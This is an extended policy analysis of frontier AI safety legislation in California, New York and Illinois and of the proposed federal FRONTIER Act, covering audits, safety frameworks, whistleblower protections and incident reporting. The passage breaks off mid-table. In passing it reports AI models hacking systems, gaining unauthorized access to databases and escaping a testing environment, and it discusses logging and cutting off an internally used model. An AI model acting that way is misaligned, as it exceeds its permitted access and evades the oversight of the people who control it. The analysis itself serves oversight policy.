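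The disclosure duty has one advantage over SB 1047's designation clause. SB 1047 left the designated person's powers undefined, so a company could have ignored that person's advice without breaking the clause. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its published framework. If the first developer released a model after its chief risk officer had tried to stop the release, the Attorney General could argue that the company had broken its own framework and seek a penalty. But that risk gives company lawyers a good reason to prefer the second developer's wording.

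It also helps only if the Attorney General finds out. An auditor would have asked the chief risk officer whether anyone had overruled her. Without an auditor, the state depends mainly on someone inside the company coming forward.

### The other late changes

Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's list supports this. The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue even for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold. Delaying a major release could easily cost more, although a company that broke several requirements could face several penalties.

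Contractors lost their whistleblower protection in the September text. The July 8 text had barred a developer from silencing the firms that helped it assess or manage catastrophic risk, or those firms' employees. The September text protects only the developer's own employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a problem by chance is not covered. In December, Winshell (2025) criticized the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

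Older California law forbids employers to retaliate against employees who report violations of the law. If a tester at an outside biology consultancy reported a developer's violation, her own employer could not lawfully punish her. But nothing in the committee's account of SB 53 would stop the developer from ending the consultancy's contract, and the consultancy's managers would know that. Leaving out outside testers was particularly unfortunate with the audits gone, because they are among the few people who see a developer's safety work without depending on the developer for a salary.

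Legislators also reduced what the public would learn about outside testing. The July 8 text would have required a developer to disclose how much time and access outside assessors had before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer had placed on what they could tell the public or officials. The September text requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer could report that an outside laboratory tested its model without disclosing that the laboratory had only three days or that the developer could veto its conclusions.

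Other changes reduced what the public would learn about incidents and developers' internal use of models. Developers would have had to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use, but now they send confidential summaries to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Some kinds of event now count as critical safety incidents only if they cause actual harm. The ban on misleading statements gained its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

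Some changes made the bill stricter. The July 8 version set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the September version lowered it to more than 50. The September text also requires a developer to "comply with" its framework. The committee's summary of the earlier duty to write, implement and publish a framework does not include those words.

### Supporters and opponents

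The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. In his July statement, Wiener argued that the bill applied only to companies already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. In September he argued that it would show that "safety does not stifle success". FPF's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters saw the bill as a first step toward transparency, while critics thought its requirements could unduly burden developers and hold back innovation.

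Anthropic is the only frontier developer that the September analysis names as a supporter. It had little to lose from a law of this kind, because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as New York's legislators found when they rewrote the RAISE Act. A company that already publishes a framework has an interest in seeing its competitors required to do the same, and in making it harder for any of them to stop when competition intensifies. That interest is compatible with sincere concern about safety, but it applies much less to an audit, which would have been a new burden for everyone.

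The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. The committee's staff acknowledged that these positions might be out of date by the September 11 hearing, because the latest amendments had appeared only the week before.

The July analysis attributes to critics of AI safety the more general argument that the evidence of danger is too limited to justify regulation and that premature rules could stifle innovation. This is a serious objection to a law that prescribes particular safeguards, since they may be the wrong ones. It is a weak objection to disclosure, because limited evidence is a reason to collect more. It is also a weak objection to the audit that the legislature removed, because an auditor can check whether a company ran the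 tests it promised even if the science of AI risk is unsettled.

The opponents' stronger arguments against the audit were its cost and the lack of qualified people, though the 2030 start date had partly addressed the lack of people. ARI argued in November 2025 that without robust third-party verification, the state might be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. That seems right for a company's duty to follow its framework, since it does most of that work in private, but it is less true of the duty to publish one, which anyone can check.

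### New York follows California

New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53. In 2026 the legislature repealed the version she signed, print S. 6953-B, and replaced it with a new text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Much of the new text matches SB 53 almost word for word.

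Legislators removed the audit requirement at some point between print A and the 2026 replacement. The replacement also lacks the designation clause, the whistleblower protections and the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the figures in print A. The Attorney General can seek them if a large developer breaks its own framework, makes a misleading statement about it, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident.

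New York adopted California's requirement that the framework cover "internal governance practices", though the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles them. New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement must list the company's major owners and name a first, second and third contact to receive government inquiries. A junior lawyer could do this job, and the law does not make the contacts responsible for what the company does with an inquiry.

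The new office may be able to improve on this because it decides what information the disclosure statement must contain. It could presumably ask which executive is in charge of the framework and what that executive has the authority to stop. It can also consider further reporting and publication requirements by regulation. It is doubtful that the office could require an outside audit this way, since the wording concerns information that developers would supply themselves.

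New York's law is stronger than California's in some practical respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The companies pay for the office that supervises them, and a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A developer that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company this large.

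### Attempts to bring outside checks back

In May 2026, before the law had taken effect, State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced S10373, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It would require every large developer to hire a "third party verifier" each year to report on four matters:

- whether the developer complied with its framework, and any instances in which it did not;
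- where the framework needs more clarity or detail before anyone can assess compliance properly;
- whether the developer's redactions in its published documents were lawful;
- whether what the developer told the public or the government was inconsistent with the verifier's findings.

This is a compliance audit with some useful additions. A developer can pass an ordinary compliance audit by making promises too vague to break, and the second item would let the verifier point these out. It would not let her criticize a promise that is clear but inadequate, such as having staff fill in a short questionnaire about weapons risks.

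The developer would have to give the verifier unredacted copies of its published documents, everything it had submitted to the state, and any other material reasonably necessary for the work. The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing, and the developer would have to link to it. The state could inspect the full report on request but could withhold it from the public.

Under S10373, the developer would still choose and pay the verifier, but payment could not depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial stake in the other. These rules would not stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a milder one the following year. The bill addresses this problem mainly through state accreditation, which would become mandatory on January 1, 2029. Until then, a developer could hire anyone who met the financial rules. The state would accredit verifiers for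 their expertise and their handling of conflicts of interest, and could revoke the accreditation. It could also temporarily bar a verifier's former employees from taking jobs with frontier developers.

This is a more practical response to the shortage of auditors than California's plan to wait until 2030. Audits would begin soon after the bill became law, and although the first few might be poor, the state could use what it learned from them when it set standards.

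Unlike print A, S10373 does not mention senior personnel or their empowerment. A verifier could examine an executive's authority only to the extent that the framework described it. For example, she could check whether a chief risk officer actually had the power to stop a release if the framework granted that power, but if it mentioned only a committee that met regularly, she could check only the minutes.

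California then regulated auditors without requiring frontier developers to use them. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed AB 1405, by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, and SB 813, the law on certifying independent verification organizations. AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a covered audit, meaning an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

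OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Its concern about fragmentation is fair for companies that operate in many places, but it would be stronger if a federal standard were close. Another weakness is that a registry does little to create demand for audits. If the legislature had kept the audit requirement in SB 53, the registry would have opened a year before frontier developers needed it. As things stand, a frontier developer can avoid registered auditors by not commissioning a covered audit.

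California has since moved closer to requiring outside checks. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that included "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight" and baseline standards set by the state instead of the companies. The Government Operations Agency drew up the recommendations after consulting Cal OES and four outside experts. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, introduced in December, would amend SB 53.

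### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its narrow definition of a reportable incident became a problem within months. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported for the local news site Mission Local that the law had not covered a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Wiener told Pho this was a mistake.

The July 8 text might have covered it. Under that version, loss of control over a model was a critical safety incident if it caused death, bodily injury or "damage to rights in money or property". A company will often lose money when an AI model breaks into its systems. Unauthorized access to a model's weights counted even if it harmed nobody. In the law as passed, both count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Because of this change, the state could not count on being told in 2026 about an event of the kind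 the law was meant to produce evidence about.

In their November 2026 study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues treat the law as a critical first step that others should follow. They note that risks that were hypothetical when it passed have since been documented, including models that found unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They want California to build its capacity for evaluation and assessment, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

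The study also lists choices California makes in implementing the law, such as which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail matters most for accountability. If officials accept a framework written in general terms, nobody can say with confidence whether the company has followed it, and the penalty for breaking it will have little effect. The study is well informed but close to its subject. One of its writers has since moved to Cal OES and another to Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

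Some of the evidence on the first year is not public because developers send their incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks to the state through a confidential channel, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Starting January 1, 2027, the law requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and the Governor anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and requires the Attorney General to do the same for whistleblower reports.

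### What an outsider can check in each state

| | New York, print A (2025) | New York, law from 2027 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible person | Protocol designates senior personnel | Framework describes governance; three contacts for inquiries | Framework describes governance |
| Outside audit | Every year, from the start | None | None |
| Unredacted framework | State can see it on request | Company keeps it for five years | Company keeps it for five years |
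| Whistleblower provisions | Employees, officers, contractors and advisers | None | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

Under either law, the public can compare a large developer's framework with the transparency report that the company publishes when it releases a model. The report must summarize the risk assessments conducted under the framework and their results. Suppose a developer has promised to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and then skips the test. If the report doesn't mention biology, a reader may notice the gap and complain to the Attorney General. But if the report says only that the company assessed biological risks and found them acceptable, the reader can't tell that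 the test was skipped. That statement might well be unlawful, but someone would first have to discover that it was misleading.

In California, the person to report a missing test would most likely be a member of the company's own risk team, and SB 53 would protect her for doing so. In New York, she would have to rely on general employment law. A verifier under S10373 could ask to see the test results.

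The public has even less information about models that a company uses only internally, because neither law requires a transparency report until the company makes the model available to others. Cal OES and New York's new office receive a summary of the company's own risk assessment, normally every three months, but neither law requires an independent check of the summary's accuracy.

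## Illinois SB 315 (2026): the first annual audit requirement

Starting in 2028, outside auditors in Illinois will check much of what California and New York accept without outside verification, including the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send to the state. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Most of the act repeats California's SB 53, and some provisions, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, come from New York. The main addition is the audit requirement, which revives SB 1047's wording on the "designation and empowerment" of senior personnel.

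### Who must comply, and when

The audit requirement applies only to large frontier developers, which Illinois defines by the same computing and revenue thresholds as California. Unlike California, however, Illinois does not expressly count the computing power that a developer intends to use. It covers anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model, but defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the computing threshold. A company partway through its first training run of that size could argue that it has no frontier model yet, but the argument is weak because it would make the words about initiating training pointless.

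The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. From that date, developers must report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report with each new model. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and send the state regular summaries of their internal-use risks. The audit duty and the duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework both begin a year later, on January 1, 2028. The delay to the framework duty matters little while SB 53 remains in force, because that law already requires frameworks from companies of this size. But an auditor who started work in Illinois in January 2028 would have a year of transparency reports to examine and only a few days of compliance with the Illinois framework duty.

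A company that later becomes a large developer has 90 days before the audit duty begins. If a developer of frontier models first earns more than $500 million in 2028, it will qualify on January 1, 2029, and must retain auditors starting April 1. The act requires a developer to retain an auditor "annually" but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports might not appear until 2029.

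### The audit, step by step

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The state does not license or approve auditors for this work. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* calls auditor qualification the question that the statute leaves unanswered. Illinois requires audits without deciding who qualifies to do them, the reverse of California's registry approach. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

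Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. These rules would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest. A developer could still replace a strict auditor after a year, as it could under New York's S10373. It is also unclear whether "financial interest" covers an auditor who sells the developer other services, such as model testing. The auditor's report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it, which might reveal such ties to readers.

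The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. It has good reason to do so, because a list of its security weaknesses would be valuable to anyone trying to steal its models. But an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes. The auditor's right of access also doesn't mention interviews, although an auditor could hardly follow good auditing practice without talking to staff.

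In the earlier example, a developer released a model without the biological weapons test it had promised. The auditor would ask for the test records, find none for that model, and report a "material deviation" along with its explanation and any recommendations. The auditor must also state whether the company "substantially complied" overall. The act defines neither term, so the auditor has to decide which deviations are material. A missing weapons test surely is, but a test that finished a week late might not be. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed, list the personnel involved, and carry the lead auditor's signature.

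The audit covers the whole section of the act that contains the framework duty, including the rules on transparency reports, internal-use summaries, misleading statements and redactions. If a company had published a claim that it assessed biological risks, the auditor would have to consider whether the claim was misleading. The auditor would not have to check incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections.

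Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must normally describe and justify the redactions. Only the following year's auditor would be able to check whether they were lawful.

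The most serious defect in the audit provisions is probably that the Attorney General can request access to the report only "with redactions". SB 1047 would have let California's Attorney General see the full version. Illinois's drafters seem to have been undecided, because another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests. Unless the Attorney General obtains the full report another way, perhaps through a lawsuit, the officials who enforce the act may know no more about the audit than the public does.

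A developer that does not have an audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. The same limits apply if it breaks its framework, misleads the public or fails to publish a required document. An unfavorable audit report carries no penalty itself, but it could give the Attorney General evidence of a punishable violation. As in California, these sums are small for companies of this size. But a company that refused an audit would have no report to publish, and its customers and competitors would notice. SB 315 has no penalties for executives or auditors, whereas SB 1047 would have penalized auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke its rules.

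### Senior personnel, employees and contractors

As under SB 1047, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior people are in charge of implementation by the developer, its employees and its contractors, and whether those senior people have real authority.

Like California's law, SB 315 requires the framework to describe "internal governance practices" but does not require the company to put anyone in charge. If the company has designated nobody, the auditor must report this, but the company has broken the law only if its framework promised to designate someone. Few companies would want to publish a finding that no senior person is responsible for preventing a catastrophe, so some may appoint an executive before the first audit. They would probably struggle to redact such a finding as a trade secret.

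The auditor's inquiry covers the executive's actual authority, whatever the framework promises about her. Suppose she asked to postpone the release until the weapons test was done, and the head of product overruled her. If the framework gave her no power to delay a release, overruling her did not violate it. The auditor should still report the episode, because it shows how much authority she has. This inquiry is broader than New York's S10373 would allow.

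The same passage also brings contractors into the audit. If an outside firm stores the model's weights, the auditor should ask whether the responsible executive can see the firm's access logs and require the firm to correct mistakes. But SB 315 lacks SB 1047's separate duty to ensure that contractors follow the plan. A contractor's lapse exposes the developer to a penalty only if it also causes the developer to violate its own framework or another part of the act.

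The main whistleblower provisions protect employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, including through an existing workplace hotline that DWT mentions, or report anonymously within the company. Officers and directors must receive the internal reports every quarter, except those that accuse them personally. The act also amends Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to bar employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a violation in good faith. This should help engineers outside the risk team, and testers at an outside consultancy whose employer might want to keep the developer happy. The amendment presumably protects only people whose employment Illinois law governs, and most leading developers are headquartered in California.

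### Why the audit survived in Illinois

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. The Senate passed it on May 21, 2026, after four floor amendments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. The Senate vote was 52 to 5, and the House passed the bill 110 to 0 on May 27, according to the website AnIntent, which credits NBC News. The audit requirement had failed in California and New York within the previous year.

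One difference between Illinois and California was the companies' position. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed SB 315 before it passed (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). In California, Anthropic had been the only frontier developer on record as supporting SB 53, and its support came after legislators had removed the audit. The trade associations NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the Illinois bill (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). But their warnings about the audit must have carried less weight once two companies that would have to pay for it had accepted it.

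The sponsors also made concessions. In committee, Republican Senator John Curran complained that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from serving as an auditor. Later amendments specified who could do the audit, what it should include and how companies could protect confidential information, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. They also moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028. CNHI reports that the state emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans requested the amendments. Anthropic therefore helped shape a bill under which it will be audited, which may partly explain why it is comfortable with the result.

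TechNet, another trade association, remained opposed after the amendments. Its representative told the committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The objection is partly right. Whether a test took place is a matter of fact, but competent auditors could disagree about whether a company "substantially complied" or whether an executive had enough authority. Since financial auditors make similar judgments, this is a better argument for setting professional standards and making auditors explain their reasoning than for having no auditors.

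The trade associations also objected more broadly that the audit was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says this objection is weak because the 2028 start leaves time to prepare and the law will itself encourage people to develop the expertise. The second point seems sound, as it did for California's abandoned plan. But that plan allowed more than four years, while Illinois allows only about eighteen months between the signing and the first audits, so the early reports will probably vary a good deal in quality.

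SB 315 also closely resembles the two state laws the companies already had. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, writes that the three laws appear to be deliberately coordinated. A company that already complies in California has little to lose from a near-copy in Illinois, and could benefit if Congress later adopts the same model. This explains the companies' support for the common template better than their support for the audit. They may have accepted the audit because it was modest, or because opposing it would have looked bad after a dispute over a different Illinois bill.

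### SB 3444, the liability bill

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms". These were harms from weapons or a model's autonomous conduct that caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. To qualify, a developer could not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol until the model's release, but it did not need an audit. People injured through a qualifying developer's carelessness, short of recklessness, would have had no claim against it.

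Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI's Chris Lehane later called the company's blanket support an oversight and said it had never supported the liability shield. This is surprising because the shield is the bill's central provision, and the protocol and report are conditions for receiving it.

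Under this design, a developer that broke its protocol before release could lose its protection against claims worth billions of dollars, which is a much stronger reason to keep promises than a $1 million penalty. The responsible executive could have used this argument against anyone who wanted to skip a test. But the bill required only a "high-level summary" of seven topics, so the safest course for a company would have been to make very few commitments and keep them. A developer could apparently also satisfy the conditions by publishing a protocol and agreeing to give a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, whether or not it followed the protocol.

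SB 315 gives injured people no new right to sue, but it preserves any rights they already have. A published audit report could therefore matter in a later negligence case, particularly if it showed that the company had ignored a recommendation.

### Can a company pass by promising little?

Critics of this kind of law object that auditing a company against its own plan rewards weak plans. ARI made this objection in its 2025 paper on SB 53, arguing that a company could in effect declare that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". A company could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its policy.

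The extreme case, a document that announced the company's indifference, would probably fail in Illinois because the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The framework must also describe the company's approach to the same ten topics as in California. The audit covers these requirements too, so the auditor could report a missing topic.

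A weak framework would pass the audit. A company could rely on the short weapons questionnaire and write that it considers using outside assessors when appropriate. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found similar language in existing frameworks, such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor can meaningfully check. The ban on misleading statements would prohibit the company from describing the questionnaire as rigorous testing, but the company could still do little and say so openly.

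ARI's point about dropping commitments also applies to Illinois. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could drop the weapons test one day, release the model the next, and publish its justification four weeks later. The auditor might question whether the company had changed its framework before the release or had violated it, but the company could settle the matter in its favor with a dated internal memo.

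Illinois legislators also had a stricter bill available, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have required a plan that, if the company carried it out successfully, would "prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk", and it would have forbidden large developers to use or deploy a model that posed such a risk. The auditor would have had to identify commitments too unclear to check, but not judge whether the plan was adequate. The Attorney General would have been responsible for enforcing the risk standard.

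| | SB 315 (enacted) | SB 3261 | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Describes ten topics | Describes ten topics and must be able to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk | Summarizes seven topics |
| Annual audit | From 2028 | From 2027 | None |
| Auditor's independence | No financial interest; payment cannot depend on the result | Auditor must be "reputable" | Not applicable |
| Unclear commitments | No specific duty to report them | Auditor must report them | Not applicable |
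| Senior personnel | Auditor assesses their designation and empowerment | No provision | No provision |
| Attorney General's access to the audit report | Redacted version | Full version on request | Not applicable |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | Unchanged | Unchanged | Protection unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly |

SB 3261 was weaker than SB 315 in some respects, since it had no rule against paying an auditor for a favorable result and did not mention senior personnel. A law that combined SB 3261's standard for the plan with SB 315's rules on independence and internal controls would have been stronger than either bill.

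Supporters of SB 315 mostly concede that it is modest and argue that it should be. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights notes that experts still disagree about safety benchmarks, which would make it hard to audit whether safety measures are adequate. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the California, New York and Illinois laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

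This is a good argument against writing a particular biological test into a statute, because the test might be obsolete within a year. It is much weaker against SB 3261's general standard, which would not have become outdated in the same way. Courts routinely apply similar reasonableness standards to new technologies. The bigger problem is that nobody could be confident in advance how a court would apply the standard to a frontier model, and a company might reasonably dislike finding out after a disaster. NYU Stern's center wants other states to go further than Illinois and set substantive standards for frameworks.

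Publicity may also partly substitute for a legal standard. Every large developer will have to publish its framework and its audit report, so customers, journalists and rival companies can compare a detailed plan with a thin one. The law firm Akerman says this approach leaves the public to make its own judgments, and calls it "buyer beware". Publicity should work best on companies that sell to cautious customers such as banks and hospitals. It will do less to reduce risks that fall mainly on people who never bought the product, as most of the catastrophic risks in the act do.

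Under SB 315, a developer may instead comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state emergency management agency has designated as equivalent. The agency may designate only rules that require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a federal disclosure law without audits would not qualify.

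## The federal FRONTIER Act: two levels of outside review

The FRONTIER Act would probably qualify as an equivalent federal law in Illinois, because its compliance audit copies most of the Illinois wording. This would hardly matter in practice, since the bill would displace the Illinois law. In return, its sponsors offer a nationwide audit and, for the very largest companies, an adequacy assessment, which no state requires.

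Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The announcement from Trahan's office mentioned an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if it hurt nobody, and give the developer 72 hours to report it.

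### Three tiers of developer

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run most of the system. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives published in July divides developers into three tiers, with each higher tier adding duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports |
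| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Safety framework; annual compliance audit; summaries of internal-use risks; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Ongoing assessment by an IVO |

A company moves up a tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. Because the revenue figure covers three years, a company can meet the revenue test for a large developer with about $17 million a year, compared with $500 million in a single year in California. But a company that had spent $3 billion and had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to write a framework or hire an auditor. A company that had spent $20 billion and had $4 billion in revenue would not face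 the second review.

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This restriction is odd because the bill also requires her to set thresholds that cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. If better training methods made models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations dangerous, only Congress could bring their developers under the law.

### The annual compliance audit

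A large developer would have to retain an outside auditor within a year of enactment or within 90 days of becoming a large developer, whichever is later, and every year afterward. The rules on the auditor's competence, financial interests and payment closely follow those in Illinois, as do most of the requirements for the auditor's report. The report must describe whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework and explain any material deviations.

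The federal auditor would have a clearer right of access than the auditor under the Illinois act, where the right to interview people has to be inferred. The federal bill lists "personnel" and "systems" along with records, so an auditor looking into the skipped biological weapons test could interview the testers and the product team, and examine the system that approved the launch.

However, the federal audit covers only the framework, while the Illinois audit also covers the developer's public statements. If the company skipped the test and then published a vague claim that it had assessed biological risks, the federal auditor would report the missing test but would not be required to check whether the claim was misleading.

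The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. The audit clause gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to the redacted version only. But another clause requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Together, these clauses seem to give Commerce the whole report, while the Attorney General, who would have to bring any federal lawsuit, would need to get it from Commerce. The drafters should probably state this explicitly.

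The bill does more than the state laws to address companies whose frameworks promise little. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for every subject a framework has to cover. The Under Secretary could decide, for instance, that a short staff questionnaire is not an acceptable way to assess weapons risks. The compliance auditor would not check whether a framework meets these requirements, because the auditor compares the company's conduct only with its own framework. The government would have to enforce the requirements, and the bill does not specify a penalty for a framework that falls below the minimum. A court might treat such a framework as a breach of the duty to have one, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

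### Who would be responsible inside the company

As in Illinois, the auditor must also assess the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation, including implementation by contractors. The phrase implies that the company has designated someone, but no section of the bill requires it to.

The other provisions do not fill the gap. The framework must cover "internal governance practices", as in the state laws. A large developer registers a primary contact with Commerce, but that person only has to receive inquiries, as in New York.

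The bill requires signatures only from the outside reviewers, not from any officer of the developer. The lead auditor certifies the results of the compliance audit, and the IVO's lead partner certifies that each assessment is accurate and omits nothing material. When a very large developer responds to an assessment, it must give Commerce the lead partner's email address and telephone number, but it does not have to name the executive who approved the response.

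This seems backwards, since the outsiders depend heavily on what people in the company tell them. An executive who had to sign the company's response would have a reason to check it first. Even without a signature, an executive who knowingly lied to a federal agency would be committing a crime under general federal law. But one who carelessly passed on someone else's mistake would risk nothing personally, and any civil penalty for a material misstatement would fall on the company.

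The Under Secretary might be able to add by regulation what the sponsors left out. Her minimum requirements have to address internal governance, so she could require every framework to name a senior person and give that person the power to delay a release. The company would then have to comply with that part of its framework, and the auditor could check whether the executive really had that power. A developer might argue in court, with some force, that Congress never asked for this, though governance rules that left open who was in charge would not achieve much.

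### What the licensed organizations would judge

Very large developers would need both the compliance audit and an independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would continually assess whether the developer's framework, governance, risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate. It would report at least every six months, or more often if it thought the risks required it. The bill expressly includes catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models.

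An IVO would also be better placed than a compliance auditor to get information. The developer can forbid the compliance auditor to take notes, but its confidentiality rules for an IVO must be "narrowly tailored". The IVO must also disclose in its report any material limits on what it could see.

The two reviews would treat the responsible executive differently. A compliance auditor could report that she had no power to stop a release. An IVO could go on to find that this made the company's governance inadequate and recommend giving her that power.

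The IVO's test, that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, could be easy to pass. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and puts the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at 1 percent. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would still pass if the company had refused to spend $50 million on a safeguard that would halve the risk. A court applying an ordinary standard of reasonable care would ask why the company had refused. The bill's definition does not require an IVO to ask this, although the Under Secretary could require it when she sets minimum requirements for assessments.

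The calculation would also be less exact than it looks. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster with much confidence, and an IVO that estimated it at 11 percent instead of 1 percent would reach the opposite conclusion. The benefits are almost as uncertain, and the developer would presumably supply most of the evidence for them.

The start date of the second review depends on Commerce. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and she could license only an applicant whose entire plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the standard. Very large developers would then have a year from the date she first licenses an IVO with capacity to take a client. If she never licensed one, because she was short of staff or disliked the idea, the duty would never begin.

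### A material weakness, day by day

If the bill became law in 2027, the first assessment reports might arrive in early 2029. In a hypothetical case, an IVO examines a very large developer that uses an unreleased model to write much of its research code. The IVO finds that the company logs only a small sample of the model's actions. It also finds that the executive responsible for the framework cannot cut off the model's access to company systems unless the head of research agrees. It calls this a material weakness and recommends that the company log all of the model's actions and let the executive cut off access without needing the head of research to agree.

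| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2029 | The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time |
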